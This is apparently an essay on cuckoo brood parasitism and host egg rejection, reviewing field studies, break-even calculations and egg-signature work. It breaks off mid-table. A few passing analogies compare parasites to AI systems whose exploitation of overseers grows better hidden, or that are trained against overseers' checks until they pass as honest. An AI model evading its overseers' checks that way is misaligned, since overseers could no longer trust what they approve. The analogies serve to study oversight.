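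A bird that has just found a foreign egg may also look more carefully at the rest of its clutch. Rejection rates alone can't separate closer inspection from a stricter threshold, since both lead the bird to remove more foreign eggs. Counting how many of its own eggs the bird throws out could separate them, because only a stricter threshold should increase that number.

Lindholm compared reed warbler populations by putting speckled white model eggs into nests at four British sites. Cuckoos had laid in none of the 448 nests on record at two Welsh sites, Llangorse Lake and Oxwich Marsh, in 0.3% of 327 nests at Pannel Valley in England, and in 9% of 809 at Wicken Fen. Warblers kept the model eggs more often at sites with less parasitism. At Wicken Fen, rejection also became less common as the season went on and cuckoos stopped laying. Lindholm found no such decline at Llangorse Lake or Pannel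 Valley.

Lindholm doubts that these differences between sites are genetic. The sites are within about 300 km of each other, and a young British reed warbler settles an average of nearly 50 km from where it hatched, so the populations keep mixing. She also argues that flexibility would be useful, because a small cuckoo population can disappear by chance. When she simulated colonies founded by a single female cuckoo, half died out within five years.

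However, Lindholm couldn't get warblers at the unparasitised sites to reject more eggs. Placing a stuffed cuckoo at the nest for five minutes had no effect at Llangorse Lake or Pannel Valley, although Davies and Brooke had used one of the same stuffed birds at Wicken Fen and found that it increased rejection. At Llangorse Lake, she then put a stuffed cuckoo on a perch among the reeds for several hours a day and played recordings of cuckoo calls, again with no effect. She also moved 35 warblers from Wicken Fen to Llangorse Lake to see whether they would start to behave like their new neighbours. She could find only two of their nests, and both pairs kept the model egg.

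These results do not show what makes a warbler more likely to reject a doubtful egg. The sight of a cuckoo may matter only where real cuckoos are already active. Štětková, Šulc and colleagues (2023), in *Egg mimicry, not the sight of a common cuckoo, is the cue*, conclude that seeing a cuckoo does not prompt great reed warblers to reject eggs. Still, the sites differ in the direction the threshold rule predicts.

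Tests on other animals have also mostly supported Reeve's model. In *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models*, Scharf, Suarez and colleagues (2020) reviewed 361 papers that cited the model and found 45 that had tested one of its predictions. About 80% of these supported the prediction, 11% partly supported it and 9% contradicted it. Reeve co-wrote the review. Most of the data in this literature come from insects, especially from tests of whether they recognise nestmates.

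One of the failures involved paper wasps whose colonies contain a parasitic wasp. The hosts meet more strangers, so they should become stricter about intruders. Instead, they let in more strangers and also turned away more of their own nestmates, and no change of threshold could produce both increases. Scharf and colleagues suggest that the parasite may interfere with its hosts' ability to tell nestmates from strangers, and that the model needs to be extended to cover this kind of manipulation.

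### How many of their own eggs do hosts destroy?

The case for accepting doubtful eggs depends on how often a host that rejects them destroys one of its own. Stokke, Røskaft and colleagues, in *Disappearance of eggs from non-parasitized nests of brood parasite hosts*, tried to measure this in eight populations of European songbirds. They marked each egg with ink and checked the nests daily until the sixth day of incubation. They then counted the nests without a parasite's egg from which exactly one egg had vanished. (They left out nests that lost more, since a predator had probably visited those.)

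They used these losses to estimate how common cuckoos must be for rejection to pay. Let $F$ be the average clutch size, $\Delta F$ the number of its own eggs that a rejecter loses by mistake, and $c$ the share of the host's young that survive alongside a parasite chick. An accepter's average success is

$$F(1-p) + c\,(F-1)\,p$$

Stokke and colleagues assume that a rejecter removes every parasite egg, so its average success is

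$$(F-\Delta F)(1-p) + (F-\Delta F-1)\,p$$

which simplifies to $F - \Delta F - p$. Setting the two equal gives $\Delta F = p\,(F-1)(1-c)$, and the break-even parasitism rate is therefore

$$p^* = \frac{\Delta F}{(F-1)(1-c)}$$

The denominator is the number of the host's own young that a parasite would destroy. For hosts of the common cuckoo, $c$, the share of the host's young that survive a parasite, is zero. If half usually survived, as may happen with a cowbird, $c$ would be 0.5 and the break-even rate would double.

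The answer also depends on how many birds in the population are rejecters. If only a few birds ever throw eggs out, those few make all the mistakes, so each must make more of them. Stokke and colleagues therefore calculated the break-even rate under several assumptions about the share of rejecters. The table gives the rate if every bird is a rejecter, and the rate if the share of rejecters equals the share of birds that rejected an obviously foreign egg in experiments.

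| Population | Nests that lost one egg | Observed parasitism rate | Break-even rate if all birds are rejecters | Break-even rate using observed rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great reed warbler, Hungary | 4 of 54 | 59.4% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Great reed warbler, Spain | 6 of 86 | 12.1% | 1.9% | 2.0% (Hungarian rejection rate) |
| Reed warbler, Spain | 17 of 229 | 2.0% | 2.9% | 23.3% |
| Marsh warbler, Bulgaria | 1 of 157 | 28.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
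| Olivaceous warbler, Bulgaria | 1 of 113 | 26.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Chaffinch, Norway | 0 of 38 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Brambling, Norway | 0 of 57 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Corn bunting, Bulgaria | 1 of 118 | 14.6% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Even when Stokke and colleagues assumed that only a quarter of the birds were rejecters, the break-even rate of parasitism stayed at or below 1.2% for every species except the reed warbler and the great reed warbler. For the great reed warbler it rose to 7.7%, still well below the rate of parasitism that species faces. They conclude that rejection errors are too rare to explain why most hosts keep foreign eggs.

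They also regard their figures as maximum estimates, because they counted every missing egg as the owner's mistake. Birds can knock an egg out of the nest by accident, and a predator can take just one. Cuckoos also take eggs without laying, as they had at 12% of reed warbler nests in earlier work that Stokke and colleagues cite. If a cuckoo does lay and the host throws out the cuckoo's egg before the researcher's next visit, the egg that the cuckoo stole also looks like the host's mistake.

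The zeros are uncertain, though. No losses occurred in 38 chaffinch nests, but the true figure could still be as high as about 8% of nests, which would put the break-even rate at about 2%.

Studies of other birds suggest that rejecting an obviously foreign egg does the host little harm. *Egg rejection in blackbirds Turdus merula* (Ruiz-Raya, Soler and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment at 104 nests in which blackbirds threw out 80–100% of model eggs that looked like another species' and at most 13% of those that looked like a blackbird's. It found no sign that the birds destroyed their own eggs, either by picking the wrong one or by damaging it while removing the model. The Norwegian chaffinches rejected 87% of obviously foreign eggs even though Stokke and colleagues found no cuckoo eggs in 220 nests. If rejection did hosts much harm, we would expect it to become less common where there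 is nothing to reject, although immigrants from parasitised populations or occasional unrecorded cuckoo eggs could also keep it going.

The break-even rate is less certain for reed warblers. Davies's calculation gives 17–19%, while the Spanish birds' losses give 2.9% if all the birds are rejecters. Most of the gap comes from the number of eggs lost by mistake. Davies's rejecters lose 0.36 of an egg per unparasitised nest, but the Spanish warblers lost only 0.074 (17 eggs from 229 nests). If we put the Spanish figure into Davies's calculation, the break-even rate falls from 17% to 4%. The rest arises because Davies's rejecters save only 1.75 eggs in a parasitised nest, whereas Stokke and colleagues assume that rejecters save every egg the cuckoo left behind.

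Davies's figure for mistakes may be too high. He took the 30% error rate from warblers that were trying to reject a mimetic egg, and assumed that it also applied to warblers with only their own eggs in the nest. But a bird with a cuckoo's egg may pick the wrong egg after noticing that something is wrong, and a bird with only its own eggs may never notice anything that would make it reject one.

The figure from Spain may be too low for a different reason. It shows how often reed warblers throw out their own eggs at their current thresholds, and birds that tolerate most mimetic eggs will rarely make that mistake. If they became strict enough to catch good mimics, they might lose many more of their own eggs. A small number of missing eggs could therefore mean that strictness does little harm, or that the birds avoid it because they would lose too many eggs.

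Stokke and colleagues partly allow for this by adjusting for the share of birds that reject. Their adjusted figure for the Spanish reed warblers is 23.3%, within the range Davies gave in 1996. But the adjustment is based on only 16 experimental nests, and the warblers rejected the egg at two of them. The eggs were also pale blue rather than mimetic, so the result is weak evidence of how many birds would try to reject a good match.

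In an experiment that Stokke and colleagues cite, researchers repeatedly showed reed warblers a cuckoo. The birds defended their nests more strongly but did not start throwing out their own eggs. This counts against Davies's view that stricter birds lose more of their own eggs, but only if the warblers had become stricter about which eggs they accepted. Lindholm's results suggest that they might not have, since her stuffed cuckoos provoked attacks without making warblers reject more model eggs.

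When a foreign egg looks obviously different from the host's own, most hosts should reject it even if cuckoos are rare. For a reed warbler with a foreign egg that closely matches its own, the parasitism rate above which rejection pays off could be anywhere from about 3% to 41%. To narrow this range, researchers would need to film nests continuously and see which missing eggs the owners had removed.

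### Recognising an egg and keeping it

These calculations mostly assume that a host that keeps a foreign egg has failed to recognise it, but Lindholm found that this can be wrong. After putting model eggs into reed warbler nests, she saw some birds grip the reeds and hammer at the model with their bills, up to 100 times in half an hour. They had evidently recognised the foreign egg and were trying to break it. At Wicken Fen, the warblers that pecked a model egg went on to reject it, but at Llangorse Lake and Pannel Valley, those that pecked were as likely to keep it as to reject it.

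The models were solid resin, which the warblers could not break by pecking, so they often had to abandon their clutch to reject one. At Pannel Valley, the birds rejected 12 model eggs, 11 of them this way. Lindholm therefore painted one of the warblers' own eggs brown to give them an odd egg they could break. The Llangorse warblers rejected these eggs more often than they had rejected the models, and about as often as the Wicken Fen warblers did. The two populations seem equally able to spot an odd egg, but the Llangorse birds are less willing to abandon a clutch to get rid of it.

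This fits the threshold rule. Abandoning a clutch is a much larger loss than throwing out a single egg, so $C$ is higher and the egg has to be much more likely to be a cuckoo's before abandoning the clutch is worthwhile. An odd egg may well be a cuckoo's at Wicken Fen, but it is almost certainly the warbler's own at Llangorse Lake, where nobody has recorded a cuckoo's egg in a reed warbler nest.

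Other hosts also keep eggs that they have recognised as foreign. Ruiz-Raya and Soler list 15 studies that assessed recognition separately from rejection, mostly by filming whether birds pecked, touched or inspected the foreign egg. Eight found birds that recognised the egg and kept it. What a host accepts is therefore only a rough guide to what it can detect. Likewise, a human overseer who approves flawed work may have missed the flaw, or may have seen it and decided that objecting was not worth the trouble.

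Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Egg‐Inspection Frequency Predicts Egg Recognition but Not Ejection in a Cuckoo Host*, examined how inspecting eggs, recognising a foreign egg and rejecting it are related in the Daurian redstart. Cuckoos that parasitise this small Asian songbird usually lay pale blue eggs, while redstart females lay either blue or pink ones. The researchers fixed a camera above each nest, nearly always inside a nest box, and added a model cuckoo egg an hour later. They counted a female as having recognised the egg if she pecked at it in the next two hours, because they never saw a redstart peck at her own eggs.

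In 96 trials, females inspected their clutch an average of 9 times in the hour before the model egg arrived and 15 times in the hour after. Seventy of them pecked at it. Females that inspected the clutch more often, or for longer, were more likely to recognise the model egg as foreign, but no more likely to throw it out.

Closer inspection may help a bird recognise an egg, as Zheng and colleagues argue, but a bird may also keep looking at an egg because it has already noticed something odd. The lack of a link between inspection and ejection is also weak evidence, because there was little variation for inspection to explain. Predators destroyed seven of the nests, and females in 80 of the remaining 89 threw the egg out. At least ten of those females had not pecked at the egg while the camera was running, so the test missed some birds that recognised it.

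Six females pecked at the egg but kept it. Five of them laid blue eggs, which look more like the cuckoo's. A bird may peck at an egg because it is suspicious but not be sure enough to throw it out. It is unclear how large a share these six make up, because the paper's figures for what the other birds did after pecking don't add up to 70.

All these trials took place during the redstarts' second round of laying, when cuckoos are a threat. The first round begins in April, about a month before the cuckoos arrive. In an earlier experiment that Zheng and colleagues cite, every redstart that recognised the foreign egg threw it out when the risk of parasitism was high, but half kept it when there was no risk.

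## How do hosts judge the risk when parasites hide?

To set a sensible threshold, a host needs to know roughly how common parasites are. Daurian redstarts may be able to judge this from the date. It is harder for reed warblers, because the parasitism rate can differ between sites a few kilometres apart and change from one year to the next. At Zhalong in north-east China, cuckoos laid in 13% of the Oriental reed warbler nests that researchers found in 2012 and in 65.5% of those they found in 2013. No fixed threshold would suit both years, so a warbler has to judge the risk from what it sees and hears. It gets very little information from a cuckoo that spends ten seconds at the nest while the owners are away.

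### Why one sighting isn't enough

At Wicken Fen in 2013 and 2014, when about 5% of nests held a cuckoo's egg, Rose Thorogood and Nicholas Davies tested what evidence reed warblers use to judge the risk. In *Combining personal with social information facilitates host defences*, they showed each of 82 pairs two wooden models, at least two hours apart. One stood at the rim of the pair's own nest, and the other stood on a neighbour's territory beside a speaker. The speaker played the calls reed warblers make when they mob an intruder, approaching it noisily, snapping their bills and sometimes striking it. These calls drew the pair over to look. Each model was either a cuckoo or a harmless parrot, which gave four combinations. Right after showing the pair the model at their own nest, the researchers painted forty small brown spots on one of the four eggs there, and they returned three days later.

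Fourteen pairs had rejected an egg. Compared with pairs that saw only parrots, rejection was clearly higher only among pairs that had seen a cuckoo at their own nest (personal information) and another that the neighbours seemed to be mobbing (social information). Neither sighting was enough alone. The speaker played the same alarm calls beside the parrot, so the calls without a cuckoo were not enough either.

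The pairs that responded had also seen a cuckoo twice, which might have caused their response. A second experiment tested this with 32 pairs. Some saw a cuckoo twice at their own nest and a parrot next door, and they rejected fewer eggs than pairs that saw a cuckoo once at their own nest and once next door. This agrees with the first experiment, but the evidence is fairly thin because only eight pairs rejected any eggs.

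Each kind of evidence is unreliable by itself. The bird at the nest might be a hawk, and real cuckoos sometimes visit only to inspect the clutch or take an egg. A cuckoo next door may never find this particular nest. Suppose that a warbler is $L_1$ times as likely to see a cuckoo at its nest if a cuckoo has laid there, and $L_2$ times as likely to see its neighbours mobbing one. If the two are independent, the probability of parasitism rises from $p$ to $p'$, where

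$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times L_1 \times L_2$$

If we set both ratios at 4 for illustration, one sighting raises a 5% risk to 17%, and the two together raise it to 46%. Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik estimated a break-even range of 19–41% for well-matched eggs, so one sighting would leave the warbler below that range and two would take it above. Where 20% of nests are parasitised, one sighting would raise the risk to 50%. This fits earlier results from Wicken Fen, where a model cuckoo at the nest increased egg rejection when about 20% of nests were parasitised, but not when fewer than 5% were.

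The same reasoning may explain why Štětková and colleagues found no clear effect of seeing a cuckoo on whether great reed warblers rejected its egg. They filmed 70 parasitised nests in the Czech Republic. The hosts rejected the cuckoo's egg at 20 of the 49 nests where they had seen a cuckoo laying, and at 6 of the 21 where they had not. After the researchers allowed for how well the eggs matched, the difference was not statistically significant, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect. Cuckoos had laid in about three-quarters of the nests in that area. With a risk that high, a warbler has good reason to suspect an odd egg even if it has not seen a cuckoo.

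### Why cuckoos gain from secrecy

A cuckoo that reed warblers notice may lose more than one chance to breed. At Wicken Fen, mobbing cuts the risk of parasitism about fourfold in the most dangerous places, near trees where cuckoos can perch and watch. Mobbing also alerts the neighbours to the cuckoo. Davies and Welbergen, in *Social transmission of a host defense against cuckoo parasitism*, showed that reed warblers became more likely to mob cuckoos, but not parrots, after watching their neighbours mob a cuckoo. Watching neighbours mob a parrot had no effect.

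Warnings can pass between species. Yellow warblers have a particular alarm call for cowbirds. *Functional neurogenomic responses to acoustic threats* reports that red-winged blackbirds, which cowbirds also parasitise, respond to this call aggressively. They do so only while laying or incubating, when a cowbird could still parasitise their nests.

Raising the alarm can also help the parasite. *Host alarm calls attract the unwanted attention* reports that the alarm calls of great reed warblers in Hungary attract cuckoos. *Exploiting Nest Defense Behavior of Hosts* describes a single case in China, in which a cuckoo found a hidden grey bushchat nest by watching the owners lunge and call to defend it.

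### Hawks that aren't hawks

Hosts that see a cuckoo may mistake it for another bird. The common cuckoo has barred underparts like those of the sparrowhawk, which kills small birds. *A parasite in wolf's clothing* (2011) altered the plumage of stuffed cuckoos and found that reed warblers were more reluctant to approach and mob those with bars. *Uncovering Dangerous Cheats* points out that a warbler that mistakes a cuckoo for a hawk may still be able to throw out the cuckoo's egg later, but one that mistakes a hawk for a cuckoo may die. Where sparrowhawks are common, warblers are therefore safer fearing every barred bird, which benefits cuckoos.

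The disguise fails against hosts that also attack hawks. The African cuckoo, which also resembles a hawk, lays almost entirely in the nests of the fork-tailed drongo, an aggressive songbird. For *Aggressive hosts are undeterred by a cuckoo's hawk mimicry*, Attwood, Lund and colleagues (2023) put models of a cuckoo, a little sparrowhawk and a dove near 93 drongo nests in Zambia. The drongos dived at the cuckoo and the hawk about equally often, and much less often at the dove. In a later trial, drongos knocked the head off a model hawk within two minutes.

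African cuckoos may use such a dangerous host because their chicks are safer in drongo nests. About 20% of drongo nests survived to fledging, compared with 10% for bulbuls and 14% for bush-shrikes that nest in similar places. However, Attwood and colleagues had too few cuckoo chicks to check whether they also survived better.

Their work also shows that parasitism is hard to measure after hosts have acted, because a low count can mean either that parasites laid few eggs or that hosts removed most of them. They found a cuckoo's egg or chick in only 10% of drongo nests in 2019 and 7% in 2021. But simulations suggest that drongos there reject 94% of cuckoo eggs, so the drongos had probably removed many before anyone checked the nests.

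Other parasites look harmless, such as female cuckoo-finches, which resemble a non-parasitic species that lives near their hosts. According to the University of Cambridge's *Cuckoos mimic 'harmless' species as a disguise to infiltrate host nests* (2015), the hosts have responded by defending their nests against every bird with that plumage. This stops them from being fooled, but they waste effort on harmless birds.

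### The female cuckoo's call

Female cuckoos often give a loud, bubbling chuckle just after they lay, which is odd given how much they gain from secrecy. To human ears, the chuckle is somewhat like the rapid call of a sparrowhawk and quite unlike the male cuckoo's two-note call. York and Davies, in *Female cuckoo calls misdirect host defences towards the wrong enemy*, tested whether it distracts hosts from their eggs. At each of 72 reed warbler nests, they painted one egg brown and put a model cuckoo on the nest. A minute after the first owner returned, they played a few seconds of one of four calls. When they checked the nests the next day, predators had taken two of the clutches.

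| Call | Nests where the warblers kept the brown egg |
|---|---|
| Female cuckoo | 13 of 17 (76%) |
| Sparrowhawk | 13 of 18 (72%) |
| Male cuckoo | 6 of 17 (35%) |
| Collared dove | 6 of 18 (33%) |

The calls had no clear effect on how strongly the warblers mobbed the model. York and Davies argue that the female's call makes the birds watch for a hawk when they should be checking their eggs. In a separate test, the female's call also put blue tits and great tits on alert. Cuckoos don't normally parasitise tits, so the tits most likely took the call for a hawk's. The effect on egg rejection had weakened somewhat by the third day, when rejection no longer differed significantly across the four calls. Even then, warblers that had heard the female cuckoo were more than twice as likely to have kept the egg as those that had heard the male.

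Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior*, doubt that the female cuckoo's call works by imitating a hawk. They played two-minute recordings to incubating Oriental reed warblers at 45 nests in two parts of China. In both places, the female cuckoo's call drove more birds off the nest than the male's call or a dove's. But at one of them, Zhalong, a sparrowhawk's call had no more effect than a dove's, which is hard to explain if the birds leave because they hear a hawk. The researchers suggest that the call's rapid rhythm makes the birds anxious. They also say the warblers may have left to attack the cuckoo, in which case the call would not have deceived them.

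### Thirty years of declining cuckoos

Since 1985, cuckoos have become much rarer at Wicken Fen, while reed warbler numbers have stayed about the same. Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, report that the parasitism rate fell from 24% in 1985 to 1% in 2012. The share of pairs that mobbed a model or stuffed cuckoo fell from 90% to 38%. Egg rejection also fell in tests with model eggs across three periods.

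| Period | Rejected an egg unlike their own | Rejected a well-matched egg, no cuckoo shown | Rejected a well-matched egg after seeing a model cuckoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | 31 of 42 (74%) | 1 of 25 (4%) | 9 of 23 (39%) |
| 1997 | 32 of 126 (25%) | 6 of 39 (15%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| 2012 | 11 of 59 (19%) | 3 of 26 (12%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

(The paper's abstract describes the fall in the first column as 61% to 11%, but these are the counts in its results.)

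The warblers had not become less aggressive in general, because they mobbed jays and sparrowhawks about as often as before. Genetic change is also an unlikely explanation, because most of the fall in egg rejection happened within 12 years, faster than a genetic model allows. Warblers also varied just as much within a single year, depending on how common parasitism was when they laid. This last comparison is less secure because it pools years with very different parasitism rates. Within 1985–86 alone, egg rejection showed the same trend, but it was not statistically significant.

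Rejecting fewer eggs made sense for the warblers when parasitism was rare. Davies estimates that, with well-matched eggs, birds that always try to reject would save 42 eggs and lose 27 per 100 nests at a parasitism rate of 24%. At a rate of 1%, they would save 2 and lose 36. Even with the much lower error rate from Spain, they would still lose about 7 to save those 2.

The risk is that cuckoos become common again before the warblers notice. The most worrying change is in how the birds respond to seeing a cuckoo at the nest (last column of the table). In the 1980s, warblers that had seen one were far more likely to reject even a well-matched egg, but by 1997 seeing one made no detectable difference. The samples are small, but they suggest that the birds had become less responsive to a warning as well as less suspicious in general. As fewer pairs mob cuckoos, their neighbours also have fewer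 chances to learn that cuckoos are about.

An overseer who checks less carefully after a long run of honest work has a similar problem. If exploitation is hard to spot, the overseer will see few cases whether it has become rare or just better hidden.

### How quickly can defences return?

There does not seem to be a long record of reed warblers recovering their defences after cuckoos returned, but experiments suggest that individual birds can respond quickly when the evidence is clear. Thorogood and Davies estimate that about 30% more pairs mob after watching their neighbours. In the 2013–14 experiments, a cuckoo at the birds' own nest and another at a neighbour's nest were enough to increase egg rejection within three days, although only about one nest in twenty was parasitised.

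The ability to reject eggs had survived too. In York and Davies's 2016 experiment, 12 of the 18 pairs that heard a dove rejected the brown egg within a day. This can't be compared directly with the 19% rejection rate from 2012, because in those tests the eggs were hard resin and the birds did not see a cuckoo first.

Stuffed cuckoos did not increase egg rejection at Lindholm's unparasitised sites, so hosts may recover their defences more slowly where cuckoos have been absent for longer. The stuffed cuckoos may have failed to increase rejection because no neighbours were mobbing a cuckoo to confirm the threat.

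Some defence persists without parasitism. In southern Finland, where the cuckoos that specialise in reed warblers are absent, warblers still mobbed a model cuckoo at 37 of 120 nests, according to *Reed Warbler Hosts Do Not Fine-Tune Mobbing Defenses During the Breeding Season* (2021). Warblers at a parasitised site in Italy mobbed at 81 of 103 nests, but the gap may partly reflect different counting rules. The Finnish team counted a pair as mobbing only if it gave at least 20 calls or bill snaps, while a single call or snap was enough in Italy.

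Some hosts also react to parasites they have never met. Kleindorfer, Evans and colleagues (2013), in *Host response to cuckoo song is predicted by the future risk*, played bird songs to superb fairy-wrens on Kangaroo Island in South Australia. The wrens responded most strongly to the song of the cuckoo that parasitises them most, and more strongly to the song of a cuckoo that does not live there than to that of a familiar harmless bird. The unfamiliar cuckoo's song may have resembled those of the cuckoos they knew.

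Birds like these could raise the first alarm when cuckoos return, and their neighbours could learn from them. No one knows how long this learning would take in the wild. The warblers in the experiments had ten minutes to look at a motionless cuckoo, but real cuckoos rarely stay still that long.

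## Can hosts keep up as mimicry improves?

A reed warbler can become more suspicious within days of seeing cuckoos. Cuckoo eggs change in response to which eggs the hosts reject, but much more slowly. Biologists call the resulting series of defences and counter-defences a coevolutionary arms race.

In the usual account, a parasite's eggs at first look nothing like the host's. Hosts that reject these eggs raise more young than hosts that keep them, so rejection becomes more common. Parasites whose eggs happen to look a little more like the host's then do better. As mimicry improves, hosts start to miss some of the parasite's eggs. Hosts can evolve to notice smaller differences, or their own eggs can become more varied, so that a parasite's egg matches fewer of them.

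Figures for the common cuckoo fit this account. Xu, Servedio and colleagues (2023), in *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, note that hosts whose eggs cuckoos match most closely reject 60–100% of foreign eggs, while hosts whose eggs they match less closely reject 0–40%. They can't show from these figures whether rejection or mimicry came first, but it is hard to see why cuckoos would evolve a close match to a host that accepts any egg.

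### Better learners, better mimics

Hosts also learn during their lives, and it isn't obvious how this affects the arms race. If learning makes hosts good enough at spotting foreign eggs, they may face little pressure to evolve a stricter inherited threshold.

Xu and colleagues first tested whether experience matters, using American robins in Illinois. They put a cowbird-sized model egg in each nest, either light blue like a robin's egg or beige with brown speckles like a cowbird's. A day later they removed the model if it was still there and added a deep blue one. Robins had rejected deep blue eggs 42% and 54% of the time in earlier tests, so the rate had room to rise or fall.

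The robins threw out 21 of 24 cowbird-like eggs but only 2 of 21 robin-like ones. They then rejected the deep blue egg at 18 of 23 nests (78%) that had received a cowbird-like egg and 9 of 20 (45%) that had received a robin-like one.

Both groups of robins got the second egg after the same interval, which avoids the main problem with Li and colleagues' test on grey bushchats. The speckled model probably made robins stricter, rather than the light blue one making them more tolerant, because 45% is close to the rate in the earlier tests. The experiment covered only two days, so it can't show whether the effect carries over to a robin's next clutch.

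The researchers' model of the arms race assumes that it does. Each host in the model lays two clutches in her life and compares the largest egg in the nest with the second largest. (Size stands for any feature in which eggs differ.) If the two sizes are $z_1$ and $z_2$, she becomes more likely to throw out the largest egg as the gap $z_1 - z_2$ grows, and the chance is 50% when the gap equals her threshold $b$. If she throws an egg out of her first clutch, her threshold for the second becomes

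$$b' = b - \varepsilon\,(z_1 - z_2)$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets how much she learns. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, a female with a threshold of 3 who throws out an egg that is 4 units larger than the next will have a threshold of 2.6 in her second clutch. She becomes stricter even if the egg was her own.

Xu and colleagues let the inherited threshold and the egg sizes of both species evolve for at least 1,000 generations. When hosts learned more, they also evolved a stricter inherited threshold, so learning did not replace evolution. The cowbirds' eggs, which are naturally larger, shrank faster than the hosts' eggs, and the two became more alike. A host with a stricter threshold may not keep fewer parasite eggs, because it also faces better mimics. Something similar could happen if developers keep training an AI system against overseers' checks as those checks improve.

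However, extra learning by hosts improved mimicry only in some cases. It improved the match when cowbirds laid in 20% of nests, unless hosts learned a great deal, in which case the match got worse. When cowbirds laid in 60% of nests or more, extra learning also made the match worse. In the cases where the match worsened, the cowbirds' eggs had become smaller than the hosts' eggs. Hosts in the model only throw out the largest egg, so a cowbird does well by laying a small one, and a strict host is then more likely to destroy her own egg. With very high learning, the inherited threshold started to loosen again. Xu and colleagues expect that hosts would then come under pressure to reject unusually small eggs instead of unusually large ones.

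### Finer discrimination or more varied eggs

*How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* compared the hosts' two options in three warblers that live side by side in Zambia. Cuckoo-finches lay their eggs in the nests of two of them, the tawny-flanked prinia and the red-faced cisticola. Nobody has recorded a cuckoo-finch egg at that site in a nest of the third, the rattling cisticola. The researchers combined ten measures of colour, brightness and pattern into a single distance between any two eggs.

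| Host | Average distance between eggs in the population | Smallest distance that hosts typically reject | Predicted rejection of real cuckoo-finch eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tawny-flanked prinia | 0.65 | 0.47 | 49% |
| Rattling cisticola | 0.46 | 0.37 | No parasite eggs to test |
| Red-faced cisticola | 0.38 | 0.28 | 52% |

Prinias have the most varied eggs and tolerate the largest differences, while red-faced cisticolas have the most uniform eggs and notice the smallest differences. Varied eggs and fine discrimination work about equally well as defences. A prinia gains little from noticing small differences if a cuckoo-finch's egg is usually a poor match, and a stricter threshold would make it more likely to reject its own odd-looking eggs.

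The two measures are not fully independent, though. The researchers tested each species with eggs from other females of that species, and used the eggs that the birds threw out to estimate the smallest rejected distance. Where a species' eggs look fairly similar, the rejected ones will tend to differ less too. Choosing close matches for every species should have reduced this problem but may not have removed it.

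### Why a near-perfect mimic can still fail

Differences between females' eggs help hosts most when each female's own eggs look alike. *How can distinct egg polymorphism be maintained in the rufescent prinia* explains that mimicry may lead hosts to evolve less variation within a clutch and more between clutches. The result is an egg signature, a colour and pattern that each female's eggs share and that differ from other females' eggs.

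Fork-tailed drongos, the aggressive hosts of the African cuckoo, have very distinctive signatures. Their eggs range from white to reddish brown and can be plain, speckled or blotched. The cuckoo's eggs cover the same range. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, measured both species' eggs in Zambia and found that the average colours differed by only 0.12 just noticeable differences, far too little for a drongo to see. A statistical classifier that used colour and pattern assigned 65% of cuckoo eggs and 67% of drongo eggs to the right species, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A similar analysis correctly classified 87% of cuckoo-finch eggs and 73% of prinia eggs. The researchers occasionally overlooked a cuckoo's egg until it hatched.

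Lund and colleagues tested what drongos notice by replacing one egg at each of 114 nests with another drongo's egg, choosing a similar-looking one where possible. The drongos still rejected 76 of the foreign eggs. In six trials a drongo threw out one of its own eggs, and in two of those it threw out the foreign egg as well. No single feature reliably predicted rejection. The best predictor was the total difference across five measures of pattern, so drongos seem to act on whichever differences are large in a particular case.

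The researchers then paired real cuckoo eggs with drongo eggs at random, 1,000 times, and used the experimental results to predict that drongos would reject 93.7% of the cuckoo eggs. When they assumed instead that every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo laid the average cuckoo egg, predicted rejection fell to 35.9%, so the drongos' success depends mostly on the variety of their eggs.

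A simple calculation shows why variety works even against a parasite that copies the whole range perfectly. Suppose that eggs differ in one feature, which follows a bell curve. Let $\sigma_W$ be the standard deviation among one female's eggs, and $\sigma_B$ the standard deviation among the averages of different females. A host compares each egg with the average of her own. Her own eggs differ from that average with variance $\sigma_W^2$. An egg from a randomly chosen parasite differs from it with variance

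$$2\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2$$

because the host and the parasite each have their own position within the range. If all females lay alike, $\sigma_B$ is zero, the two variances are equal and the host has nothing to go on. A host that throws out 6% of her own eggs will then keep 94% of the parasite's. If females differ from one another three times as much as their own eggs vary ($\sigma_B = 3\sigma_W$), the same 6% error rate lets her keep only 33% of parasite eggs. With five such features that vary independently, a host that rejects an egg for a large difference in any one of them keeps just 1.5%.

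So closely mimicking the eggs of the host's species is not enough to fool a host that knows her own eggs. The Oriental reed warblers that accepted every egg from other females of their species would get much less protection from a signature, an egg pattern distinctive to each female.

The 93.7% rejection rate is uncertain, as Lund and colleagues acknowledge, because they had only 28 cuckoo eggs. The pattern differences also explained only about 30% of the variation in the drongos' decisions. Cuckoo eggs turned up in 17.3% of 196 drongo nests. If these were all from the 6.3% that drongos accept, cuckoos would have to lay nearly three eggs per drongo nest. Many of the eggs may not have been rejected yet, but the true rejection rate could also be lower.

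If the estimate is right, African cuckoos breed very slowly. If a female lays 20 eggs a year, drongos would accept 1.26 of them. Only about a fifth of drongo nests survive, so she would produce 0.25 fledglings a year, compared with 5.4 for a common cuckoo that lays the same number of eggs. Over a life of eight or nine years she would produce about two fledglings, which would replace her and a mate only if both survived to breed. Lund and colleagues suggest that a long life may make up for the slow breeding, or that cuckoos from areas with less discriminating drongos keep moving in.

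### Eggs that come in distinct kinds

A signature doesn't remove the trade-off between acceptance and rejection errors, because a female's own eggs vary a little and some parasite eggs will look close to them. In *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a host that makes unusually few errors of either kind.

Researchers studied four hosts of the cuckoo-finch in Zambia. At each nest they replaced one egg with an egg from another female of the same species, and counted the new egg as accepted if it was still there after four days. In two of the hosts, the tawny-flanked prinia and the red-faced cisticola, egg colour and pattern vary continuously. Zitting cisticola eggs fall into six distinct types, each with a blue or white background and either pale speckles, dark speckles or pale blotches.

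| Host | How its eggs vary | Trials | Foreign eggs kept in the trials | Estimated share kept if parasites lay at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
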